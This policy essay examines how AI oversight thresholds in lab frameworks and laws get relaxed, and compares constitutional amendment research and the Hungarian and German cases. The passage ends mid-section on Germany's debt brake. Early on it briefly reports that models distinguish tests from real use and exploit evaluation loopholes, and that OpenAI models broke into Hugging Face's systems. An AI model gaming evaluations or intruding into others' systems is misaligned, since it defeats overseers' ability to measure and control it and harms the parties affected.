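# Amendment rules for AI oversight thresholds: how to keep them from being relaxed step by step

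## What an oversight threshold is and how one can be relaxed

An oversight threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or size at which an AI developer must do further testing, strengthen safeguards, report to a regulator, or halt. Developers write these thresholds into their own policies and legislatures write them into law, and each can change its own. An amendment rule specifies who may change a threshold, by what vote, with what notice and on what evidence.

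The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Because one such model can draft a contract, debug software and explain a chemistry procedure, its developers cannot infer its dangers from its purpose and have to test for them with capability evaluations. An evaluator might set the model a series of hacking exercises, or give it to volunteers without scientific training and see whether they get further with a laboratory task than volunteers who have only a search engine. The results are estimates, and they have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant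 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for any threshold, which only works if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Capability thresholds and computing thresholds

Laboratories mostly use capability thresholds, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as predefined levels of dangerous capability that trigger heightened protections or restrictions. A laboratory sets its thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that also describes what happens when a model crosses one. For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sets its biological threshold at a model that would enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

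When a model crosses a threshold of this kind, the laboratory usually tightens security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run, and adds safeguards against misuse by customers. If the safeguards fall short, many frameworks call for a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. In all twelve, the company says it expects to revise the document. Where the passages METR quotes name a body that approves revisions, that body is inside the company.

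Most of these frameworks followed a promise by sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, to publish one each. The UK government announced the promise in May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul. In the full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explicit processes to follow when a model reaches them. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and a company's approach "may evolve", in which case the company should give the public an update with reasons. The text does not specify who should approve such a change.

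Legislators have preferred countable measures, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26. Some laws add a size test, such as annual revenue, to spare small firms the heavier duties. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when they cannot yet run capability evaluations, but compute is only a proxy for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using it as a first filter, so that crossing the threshold triggers notification and closer testing, and the test results then inform the choice of safeguards.

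The two kinds of threshold now depend on each other. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds, but it lets each developer decide where to set them.

### Four routes of relaxation

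A relaxation is any change that makes a threshold harder to trigger or its consequences lighter; a tightening does the opposite. A threshold can be relaxed in four ways, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all.

Suppose a laboratory's framework requires a controlled trial of each new model, in which one group of volunteers attempts a harmless practice task in virology with the model and a control group attempts it with ordinary internet access. If the group using the model succeeds at least twice as often, the laboratory will not release the model until an outside team has spent six weeks trying, and failing, to break its safeguards. The laboratory tests a new model, and the control group succeeds 10% of the time while the group using the model succeeds 24% of the time, so the model has crossed the threshold.

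In a formal amendment, the board votes to replace "twice" with "three times". The ratio is 2.4, so the release goes ahead. Anyone who kept the old text can compare it with the new text, and the vote is subject to whatever amendment rule the laboratory has.

**Redefinition.** The threshold stays at "twice", but the research staff revise the trial protocol to let the control group also use last year's public models, plausibly arguing that everybody else can. Now 16% of the control group succeed, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the model drops below the threshold without a board vote. Real frameworks can be redefined in similar ways. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the next version dropped both the figure and the dates, while the announcement described the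 capability levels as "sharpened". Sometimes a generous reading is enough, without any edit. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported on whether they had met OpenAI's "critical" standard. This was open to dispute partly because of the phrase "of all severity levels".

**Exception or waiver.** The threshold's text and the trial stay the same, but the chief executive gives forty corporate customers access to the model during the six weeks. A framework can also include exceptions from the start. For example, a competitor clause lets a laboratory lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without similar ones. After a waiver, the written threshold still applies to the next model, but whoever next requests a waiver can cite the earlier one as a precedent.

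A threshold can be relaxed by **drift**, without anyone deciding to change it. Two years later, the rule still sets the limit at twice the control group's score, the control group still has ordinary internet access, and the trial still gives volunteers a chat window. Outside the trial, people now run models as agents that operate laboratory software by themselves. The newest model scores 18% in the chat window, a ratio of 1.8, and goes straight to release, although as an agent it would have helped a novice far more than the model that once failed the test.

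Compute thresholds drift faster, because better training methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about two years at the slowest rate, or under seven months at the fastest. Anthropic has already trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The company had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone can miss capable models and that the company has proposed 10^25 since June, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

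Drift complicates the obvious remedy of making thresholds hard to change. Locking the text stops a board from changing it to "three times", but it also stops a regulator from lowering a compute threshold that has become outdated. It does not prevent relaxation through redefinition or waivers.

The routes also combine. Erosion is a series of small relaxations that together remove much of the protection. If the laboratory cuts its six weeks of testing to five, then four, then three, each cut looks modest compared with the previous version, but together they halve the testing time. The best count of such changes so far comes from Zhu, who compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Another 173 changes were additions, so loosening made up a little under half of the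 total. Where the company had published some account of its revision, 70% of the weakenings were not clearly identified in it, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Only 69 of the changes concerned triggers and thresholds, so the figures are better evidence about the general direction of revision than about thresholds.

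### Why a sincere body may want to relax its own limit

None of this requires bad faith. When the invented laboratory wrote its six-week rule, it had no model near the threshold, so the rule did not constrain it that year. The rule also had immediate benefits, because worried employees stayed and legislators had one less reason to step in. The rule becomes a burden later, when the laboratory has a finished model, a release date that the sales staff have already given to customers, and a rival launching next month. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that was best for its maker when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out, even though the maker's goals have not changed.

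The distribution of costs and benefits makes the pull stronger. Say each week of delay costs the laboratory $50 million in sales, or $300 million for the six weeks. Say the outside attack lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $1 billion on average to everyone the disaster could reach. For the public the wait is a bargain. The laboratory and its shareholders, however, would bear perhaps a fiftieth of the damage, so their own share of that benefit is $20 million, and they pay the $300 million themselves. (All of these numbers are invented, and the last probability is one that nobody knows how to estimate well. That uncertainty tends to favour the sales figure, which somebody can put on a slide.)

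A regulator has no product to sell, but it also comes under pressure to relax a threshold. A few companies know almost exactly how much the threshold costs them and can pay people to argue against it. The millions of people it protects each have only a small stake in it, and most have never heard of it.

Competition also creates pressure to relax thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, the others feel pressure to match it rather than keep stricter safeguards. A company can then relax a threshold it still believes in, because being the only one to keep it would add little safety and lose customers.

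All this suggests that companies will tend to favour relaxation, but they sometimes push for stricter rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 would also tighten the rules, and McCandlish expects it to burden Anthropic more than most other developers. Both cases concern laws, which also bind rivals and so remove part of the reason to relax. A company could consistently want a stricter law and a looser framework of its own.

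### Which relaxations are right

Early thresholds were guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' versions as ad hoc, with limited justification, and publishing a guess is not a reason to keep it permanently. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

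The case for raising a threshold is clearest when the threshold is based on computing power. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, many of them far behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators will have to either handle large numbers of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Because training is also becoming more efficient, the same threshold can be too high to catch a dangerous model trained with less computing power and too low to exclude many models that are not dangerous.

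Some laboratories say in advance that they may relax their rules. Magic, which builds coding models, writes that it may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that models beyond it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board would have to approve the change, with input from outside advisers. Microsoft's framework says that better science may make existing requirements unnecessary. These provisions are sensible, but outsiders also need a record of what changed and why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that some commitments may be weakened because the original proved badly calibrated, but that without a change log and stated reasons, an observer can hardly tell such a correction from a company backing away from its commitment.

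One workable way to tell justified relaxations from unjustified ones is to look at what the body has learned since it set the threshold. A relaxation is justified if new evidence shows that the old threshold gave less protection, or burdened the public more, than the body believed. It is unjustified if the only change is that the threshold has started to constrain something, because the body knew when it set the threshold that this would eventually cause a delay, and intended it to.

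Many cases fall between the two, including the invented laboratory's new control group. Last year's models are public, so the harm that the new model *adds* may be smaller than the first trial suggested, and a careful scientist might have proposed the change in a quiet year. But if every laboratory resets its baseline to whatever its rivals have already released, the permitted level of danger rises with each release and no model ever doubles its baseline. The timing also matters, since the proposal came after the 24% result and before the launch. An amendment rule has to allow well-founded corrections and block all other changes. Because motives can't be inspected, the rule has to depend on things that people outside the decision can check, such as the date of the proposal, the evidence attached to it and the interests of whoever approves it.

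## National constitutions: whether harder amendment means less change

National constitutions are the longest record of bodies that set limits for themselves and later want to change them. States have adopted roughly 800 constitutions since 1789, and political scientists have compared their amendment rules with how much the constitutions later changed. Researchers have argued for three decades about whether harder procedures lead to fewer changes, partly because they measure both difficulty and change in different ways.

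### Scoring a procedure

Most later work either uses or criticizes a method developed by the political scientist Donald Lutz. Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined all amendments to the constitutions of the fifty American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He broke each amendment procedure into steps, gave each step points for difficulty and added up the points. In the slightly modified version described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), a simple majority in a single-chamber parliament earns 0.5 points. A three-fifths majority in both chambers of a two-chamber parliament earns 1.25, and a referendum that needs a simple majority adds another 1.5.

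Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* scores 106 democracies, with higher scores for constitutions that are harder to amend. The Czech Republic, which requires only a three-fifths vote in both chambers, scores 1.25. Adding a referendum would raise its score to 2.75, level with Denmark. Australia scores 4.65. Only 0.65 of that comes from parliament, where an absolute majority of one chamber (more than half of all its members, present or not) can start the process. The other 4.00 comes from the referendum, which must win a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. The United States scores 5.10, and only Micronesia, at 6.00, scores higher.

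Lutz found that constitutions were amended less often when the procedure was harder and more often when the text was longer, presumably because a long text has more provisions that can go wrong. An equation combining length and difficulty predicted amendment rates close to those he found across countries.

Some countries are far from the pattern. Japan scores 3.10, two points easier than the United States, yet it had not amended its constitution since 1947 as of 2022, when the legal scholar Richard Albert published *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* Belgium and the Netherlands also score 3.10, and both have rewritten large parts of their constitutions since 1947.

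The points also depend on judgement. When a step was not on Lutz's list, Pew scored it as the nearest item that was. Tsebelis (2021) notes in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that another researcher tried to extend the index to new countries without success. The score can also miss a step that adds delay but requires no extra votes. The Local explains that Norway's parliament can vote on a proposed amendment only after the following general election, yet Norway scores 0.80, the same as Hungary, which has no such wait.

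Later researchers built rival indices that agree poorly with one another. Some measure the size of the majority required, others the number of bodies that must approve. Constitution-writers tend to trade one protection for the other. Tsebelis's *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (2025), a chapter of his later book, reports that 89% of countries requiring approval from a single body also require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52% of those requiring approval from three. Some constitutions therefore rate as rigid on an index based only on majorities but flexible on an index of approving bodies.

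### Amendment culture

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), the law professor Tom Ginsburg and the political scientist James Melton concluded that amendment rules might not explain how often constitutions change. They proposed that each country has an amendment culture, a settled habit of changing its basic rules often or seldom, regardless of what the procedure demands. They could find no cross-national measure of such attitudes, so they used how often the country had amended its *previous* constitution as a proxy.

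Their test covered 790 constitutions, past and present, from dictatorships as well as democracies. They used the required majority, the number of bodies that could propose or had to approve an amendment, the need for votes in several sessions, the length and age of the text, and a few other features to predict the years in which a country passed an amendment. When they added the country's earlier amendment rate, it predicted better than any of the rules. The procedural features were never statistically significant, and some ran opposite to what was expected, with countries that had higher voting thresholds amending more often. Only the number of approving bodies ran in the expected direction, with more bodies going with fewer amendments.

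If this is right, a body used to rewriting its policies would keep rewriting them whatever majority its amendment rule required.

The stand-in has a problem, though, which is easiest to see in the American case. The United States had one earlier constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and never amended it, so on this measure its amendment culture is as restrictive as a culture can be. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment. The zero may only show that unanimity among thirteen states was nearly impossible to get. (The founders' attitude to change was hardly timid, since they threw out the whole document within a decade.)

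George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, found the same problem elsewhere when he compared successive constitutions in countries that were democracies in 2013 (*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, 2025). Most had adopted a new constitution without making amendment harder or easier. Changes in difficulty were more common in countries that had come out of dictatorship, but most of those also kept the same level. The old amendment rate could therefore predict the new one because the rule stayed the same. His sample is much smaller than Ginsburg and Melton's 790 constitutions, so it casts doubt on their interpretation but doesn't settle whether it holds for the full set.

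Tsebelis also makes a statistical objection: when researchers predict something partly from its own past, they tend to overestimate the influence of the past and underestimate that of other causes. He built artificial data in which one procedural feature and the previous amendment rate each had a true effect of 0.8. With a hundred cases, the usual method estimated 0.10 for the procedure and 0.98 for the previous rate. The 0.98 shows the inflation he predicted. The 0.10 is weaker evidence that the method underestimates the procedure's effect, because its standard error is about 0.8, so the sample was too small to estimate that effect precisely.

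### Hard rules and easy rules

Tsebelis's theory starts from the veto player, a person or body whose agreement a change needs. His index adds up the share of votes each veto player needs to approve the change. Greece, for example, requires approval from two successive parliaments with an election in between, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. Two chambers with the same party composition count as one, because the second would never block what the first had passed.

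The last point explains much about when an amendment procedure constrains change. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, the EU moved to restrict semi-automatic firearms, and the Czech interior minister proposed a constitutional right to use firearms in defence of the state. The proposal passed the lower house by an overwhelming margin but fell short of the required three-fifths in the Senate, where the parties had different strengths, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter by Tsebelis. In Mexico before 1994, by contrast, one party, the PRI, held the required supermajority (a share above one half, such as two thirds) on its own and could change the constitution at will, as *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* points out.

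In the main test, Tsebelis compared this index with amendment rates in 103 democracies. He left out dictatorships because the effect of a constitution's rules is hard to measure where rulers ignore them. He also asked country experts to rate the importance of each amendment, and his own team supplied the ratings where no expert replied.

Harder rules went with fewer amendments on average. His fitted line predicts amendments in about 37 of every 100 years of democracy for a country scoring 0.5, at the flexible end, and in about 7 for a country scoring 1.5. If only the significant and fundamental amendments count, the figures are about 18 and 3.

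He also predicted that amendment rates would vary widely among countries with easy rules and cluster near zero among those with hard ones. A very hard rule keeps amendments rare regardless of what politicians want, while under an easy rule they depend on whether anybody wants them. India and Spain have similar scores near the flexible end of his index, yet India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often. The data fit the prediction well for significant and fundamental amendments, where the spread shrinks by nearly two thirds between index scores of 0.5 and 1.5. For all amendments together, the narrowing is too weak to be statistically clear.

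This pattern helps explain why earlier studies found so little. Amendment rates vary widely among countries with flexible constitutions, so a researcher who fits a straight line through all countries and looks only at the average may conclude that rules hardly matter. Still, the rule does not strongly predict how often any one country amends its constitution. In the earlier version of the analysis, which covered 94 democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in rigidity went with a third of a standard deviation fewer amendments, so the rule alone accounted for only about 11% of the variation.

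Something else has to create the demand for amendments. In a 2023 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Blake and colleagues proposed social capital, meaning trust in political institutions, membership of groups, and habits such as petitioning and protest. Their idea is that people who trust each other and already work together find it easier to assemble the coalition that an amendment needs. As Tsebelis summarises the results, both the rules and social capital mattered in the comparison between countries, and within a country amendments were more frequent when social capital was higher.

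Tsebelis accepts the second finding as a productive use of the idea, since comparing a country with itself largely holds the amendment rule constant. He doubts the first. When he retested 57 of the countries, neither political trust nor group membership had a significant effect. Civic activism did, but only when he counted trivial amendments along with important ones. The amendment rule had a significant effect in seven of the nine versions of the test.

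### How long constitutions last

An amendment rule can also fail by being too hard, because people who cannot amend a constitution may replace it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions adopted by independent states since 1789. It classes a change as an amendment if it followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if it did not. By the time of the study, countries had replaced 518 of these constitutions and suspended another 82. The average lifespan was 17 years, and an estimated 19% of constitutions reach the age of fifty. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton, Albert gives the average lifespan of constitutions in democracies as 43 years.

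Ease of amendment was among the strongest predictors of a constitution's survival. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Elkins and colleagues argue that a leader who runs into a constitutional limit can either adapt the constitution or discard it, and that discarding it becomes more attractive the harder it is to adapt. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru could not get amendments past their legislatures and instead oversaw new constitutions that extended the president's term.

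The 70% and 13% figures depend on a measure of how easy constitutions are to amend, which the researchers based on estimates of how likely an amendment was under each combination of procedural rules. Ginsburg and Melton, two of the three researchers, later reported that such rules hardly predict amendment at all. If that is right, it is unclear what the researchers measured. Tsebelis found that the rules do predict amendment in his data, which would support the measure, at least for democracies.

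A constitution can also survive while losing a particular limit. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents who wanted another term got amendments passed to remove the term limits that blocked them, and the constitutions stayed in force. These cases count as successes in a study of endurance, but to someone who cared about the term limit, they look much like Venezuela. The limit did hold in Mexico, whose 1917 constitution allows a president a single term. Elkins and colleagues credit that constitution's public standing, which made breaking it politically damaging. The amendment rule can't have been the obstacle, at least while the PRI could change the text by itself.

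### Change without amendment

The rate of amendment in the United States has varied widely under the same written procedure. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and 27 of roughly 12,000 attempts since the founding have succeeded. About a century ago, the country passed four amendments in less than a decade, and some members of Congress were so worried by the pace that they proposed making the procedure harder. Today, by Albert's account, the procedure is practically impassable because the parties are too divided to form the required majorities.

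The procedure has also become harder to complete as the number of states has grown, because a fixed percentage of a larger group is harder to collect. Albert cites a calculation by the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon that three quarters of thirteen states was about as hard to reach as 62% of fifty would be now. That would be 31 states, but the Constitution still requires 38. The rule's effect has changed while its wording has stayed the same, much as happens with a fixed compute threshold.

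When formal amendment stalls, judges may instead reinterpret the text, legislatures may pass ordinary laws of constitutional weight, and presidents may alter practices that the text never described. David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001) that most American amendments have only recorded changes that society had already made or would have made anyway. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment to let it regulate child labour. Too few states ratified it, but the Supreme Court upheld such regulation anyway in 1941.

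Albert is more worried, because he thinks some of the reforms Americans consider most urgent can't be achieved by either route. The two views seem to me partly compatible if one looks at the wording of particular clauses.

A court can stretch a vague phrase such as "commerce among the several states" to cover child labour, but it can't do that with the clause that gives every state two senators, because the clause contains a number. Similarly, a laboratory can reinterpret an oversight threshold such as "substantially accelerating" without a vote, but it has less room to reinterpret 10^25 FLOP, at least until somebody redefines which operations count.

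*The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in American history, and that an amendment's success has not depended mainly on following the written procedure.

In *Measuring Amendment Difficulty*, Albert calls rankings of amendment difficulty based on the written rules "doomed to failure" because they leave out unwritten changes to the procedure, reverence for the text, and cultures that can speed up, divert or paralyse amendment. Tsebelis replies that these influences push in different directions in different countries and so cancel out in a large sample. In his simulation, the unwritten influences varied two and a half times as much as the written rules, and with a hundred countries he still recovered the true effect of the rules almost exactly.

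That reply works only if the unwritten influences are unrelated to the written rule. Elkins and colleagues give a reason to think the two are related. They treat amendment and reinterpretation as partial substitutes, with pressure on the courts growing where amendment is hard. The reply also offers little help to someone drafting a rule for a single organisation, who has no sample of a hundred across which the unwritten influences could cancel out. In the same simulation, the written rules explained under 6% of the variation between countries.

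### Which disagreements are real

Ginsburg and Melton contradict Tsebelis. Both sides count the years in which a country amended its constitution, but they disagree about whether the amendment procedure affects that count. Part of the disagreement comes from the dictatorships in the larger sample, and part from what each side thinks a past amendment rate measures. For democracies, Tsebelis has the stronger case. The past amendment rate, used as a stand-in for culture, is too closely tied to the old rules to show that rules are unimportant, and his data show that the procedure has a modest effect.

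The disagreement with Albert is mostly about different quantities. If a hard procedure pushes change into the courts, the number of amendments falls, as Tsebelis found, but the constitution may change as much in practice as before. His result supports the claim that harder amendment means fewer amendments, but counting amendments can't show whether it means less change. The work on lifespans measures a third quantity and is consistent with his result, since a rigid constitution can have few amendments and still be short-lived.

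None of these counts separates amendments that loosen a limit on power from those that tighten one, the distinction that matters most for oversight thresholds. The constitutional evidence gives no reason to think that a uniformly hard procedure would stop relaxations more often than improvements.

### What carries over to a board or an agency

For a company, the most useful lesson is that the independence of the approvers can matter more than their number. Suppose a laboratory's framework requires the head of safety, the chief executive and a majority of the board to approve any change to a threshold. Counted naively at 0.5 each, the three approvals total 1.5, about as rigid as the most rigid democracies on Tsebelis's scale. But if the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety and chose most of the directors, the three will usually want the same thing, and the procedure behaves like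 a single approval. They also share an employer, and perhaps hold its stock. A rule with two approvals, one of them from a body that the company neither appoints nor pays, could well be stronger.

Supermajority requirements carry over less well to company boards, because boards are small. In a parliament of 200, moving from a simple majority to two thirds raises the requirement from 101 votes to 134. On a board of nine, it rises from five to six, so the chief executive has to persuade only one more director. Companies can also change the outcome by replacing a director or adding two seats, both of which are far easier than adding states to a country.

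Companies also lack most of what makes a constitution hard to break. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution works by giving citizens and politicians a shared standard for recognising violations, so that they can resist them together. A company's published framework can help employees, customers and journalists do this a little. But replacing a constitution usually takes a convention, a referendum or a coup, whereas a company can withdraw its framework and post a new one the same day. Very rigid rules are therefore even riskier for a laboratory than for a country, unless a law or a contract stops the laboratory from replacing its framework.

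An agency is closer to the constitutional case because it works under a statute it cannot replace, and a court can strike down a change that skipped the required steps. But the legislature can rewrite the statute by ordinary majority, and where a single official heads the agency, a new government can replace the only person inside it who can block a change.

The biggest difference is the timescale. The democracies in Tsebelis's sample amended their constitutions in about one year out of four, and the research follows them over decades. AI developers have revised their frameworks several times within a few years, so there is no long record of a laboratory's amendment culture, and a single change of leadership could overturn that culture. Norway's wait for the next election would be far too long for a capability threshold. But the wait is meant to ensure that the people who propose a change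 are not the only ones who decide on it, and that the decision comes after the immediate pressure has passed. To serve the same purpose at a laboratory, a delay would have to last until after the launch of the model that prompted the proposal.

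## Hungary and Germany: two-thirds rules under pressure

In Hungary, a single party list won enough seats to amend the constitution alone in 2010, and a rival party's list did the same in 2026. In March 2025, the outgoing German parliament amended the constitution after voters had already elected its replacement. All three majorities followed the written procedure. Statistics on constitutional rigidity average over such episodes, so this section follows each one step by step to show where a two-thirds rule fails.

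### Hungary's four-fifths rule

Hungary has a single-chamber parliament, and after the fall of communism, amending the constitution required the votes of two thirds of all members. In 1994 a coalition of Socialists and liberals won 278 of the 386 seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. In 1995 the coalition chose to limit its own power by adding a clause that required a four-fifths vote of parliament, or 309 members, to set the rules for preparing a new constitution. The coalition was 31 votes short of that, so it would need support from part of the opposition.

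The clause did not cover itself, however. Deleting it was an ordinary constitutional amendment, which took two thirds, or 258 votes.

In April 2010 an alliance of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and the small Christian Democratic party KDNP won 263 seats, or 68%, with about 53% of the party-list vote. Its seat share exceeded its vote share mostly because it won 173 of the 176 single-member districts. In July it repealed the four-fifths clause by a two-thirds vote. *New constitution passed* (D&T, 2011) reports that the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, passed on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention. The Socialists and a green party boycotted the vote. The 262 votes were four more than needed, but 47 fewer than the old clause would have required to set the rules for drafting a constitution.

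Supporters had a reasonable case. Osvat and Osvat (2011) recount that, between the two rounds of the election, the rival parties repeatedly warned voters that a two-thirds win would mean a new constitution. Hungarian Review's *May There Be Peace, Freedom and Accord* stresses that the alliance won its supermajority in democratic elections and passed its laws under the universal parliamentary rules.

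This is a better defence of the result than of the repeal. In *Governing Without Being in Power*, the legal scholar Bakó (2022) explains that Hungary introduced its two-thirds requirements to guarantee compromise, when probably nobody expected one party to reach two thirds alone. Once a party did, the requirement lost its purpose, and she argues that Fidesz should logically have raised it. The 1995 clause had already raised the requirement for constitution-making, but the alliance deleted that clause.

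A protection is only as strong as the easiest way to remove it. If an act needs 80% of the votes but 67% can delete the clause that requires the 80%, then 67% is enough, with one extra vote to delete the clause first. A self-protecting rule closes this route by requiring the same majority to change the rule itself. South Africa's constitution, for example, requires 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces to change either its founding values or the subsection that sets this requirement. Drafters still have to close other routes, such as adopting a whole new document by a lower vote or changing who gets to vote.

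### What happened to the laws Fidesz entrenched

Fidesz also relied heavily on cardinal laws, an existing category of statute that parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. By 2026 the constitution reserved around 35 areas for them, from family policy to taxation (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*). A later government with only a simple majority could not change these laws.

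The two-thirds rule hardly constrained Fidesz itself. The government had announced a constitution as rigid as granite, but Bakó counted nine amendments by early 2022. After the Constitutional Court struck down several laws, including one that made homelessness a crime, the Fourth Amendment of 2013 wrote some of the annulled provisions into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the substance of amendments. The government replied to critics that most of the new provisions authorised future laws but did not require them, and so did not limit later governments without a two-thirds majority.

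Fidesz also used its supermajority to pass an electoral law that helped it keep that majority. The law let winning candidates transfer their surplus votes to their party's national list, and Bakó cites an estimate that this gave the governing party seven extra seats in 2014. That year the alliance won 133 of 199 seats, just enough for two thirds, with about 45% of the list vote. Fidesz governed with a two-thirds majority for 14 years in total, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026).

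Bakó thought it very unlikely that an opposition could win two thirds, and she advised a future government on how to govern under the Fidesz constitution. In April 2026 Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 53% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats (ConstitutionNet, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*), more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority.

The entrenched rules then fell quickly. On 15 June parliament voted 135 to 50, with six abstentions, to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, counting all terms since 1990, which keeps Orbán from returning, as Brussels Signal's *Magyar bars Orbán return with eight-year limit on prime ministers* (2026) explains. On 13 July the Seventeenth Amendment passed by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).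 It removed the president and ended the terms of four constitutional judges. It also released several subjects from the two-thirds requirement, among them tax policy and, as the law firm CMS lists in *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, the basic rules of the pension system. Parliament kept the requirement for electoral law and the Constitutional Court. (The government's June plan also covered the law on farmland sales, but the Hungarian Ministry of Justice's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the official translation of the text in force on 19 July, still leaves rules on acquiring farmland to a cardinal law.)

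The entrenchment held for about fifteen years against everyone except parties with two thirds of the seats, and a party that reached two thirds could undo it within three months of the election. It protected the useful parts no more than the self-serving ones. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) is by three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that largely shares the new government's aims. They accept that the president's removal could be justified, but object that the public had only five days to comment and that the government barely gave reasons. They also criticise a new twelve-year limit on members of parliament, which mainly affects the opposition. By Gizińska's count, it bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

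Two thirds of parliament can still adopt an entirely new constitution, and the government plans one. In December 2026 it opened a bill on the drafting process to public comment until 15 January. Under the bill, a forty-member body would assist with the drafting. The governing party would choose ten members, the opposition in parliament six, and parties outside parliament, civil organisations, legal institutions and academic bodies the rest (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Magyar has also promised a referendum. But the body will have no power to decide, and the government will write the final text (Gábor 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*). The body can therefore advise the government and perhaps embarrass it, but cannot veto the text.

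Tisza's plan for the electoral system may matter more. According to Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, the party wants a more proportional law that would make two-thirds majorities less likely. Under strict proportionality, 53% of the vote would yield about 106 of the 199 seats, 27 short of two thirds. The constitution's two-thirds requirement would stay the same, but a party with that result would again need support from outside its own ranks to meet it.

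### Germany's debt limit

Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires two thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. In 2009, after the financial crisis pushed up public debt, both chambers used this procedure to entrench the debt brake. It limited the federal government's structural deficit, meaning the deficit after adjusting for the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP, and from 2020 it allowed the states no structural deficit. The brake was meant to bind later governments that would find borrowing convenient, so it addresses much the same time inconsistency as an oversight threshold.

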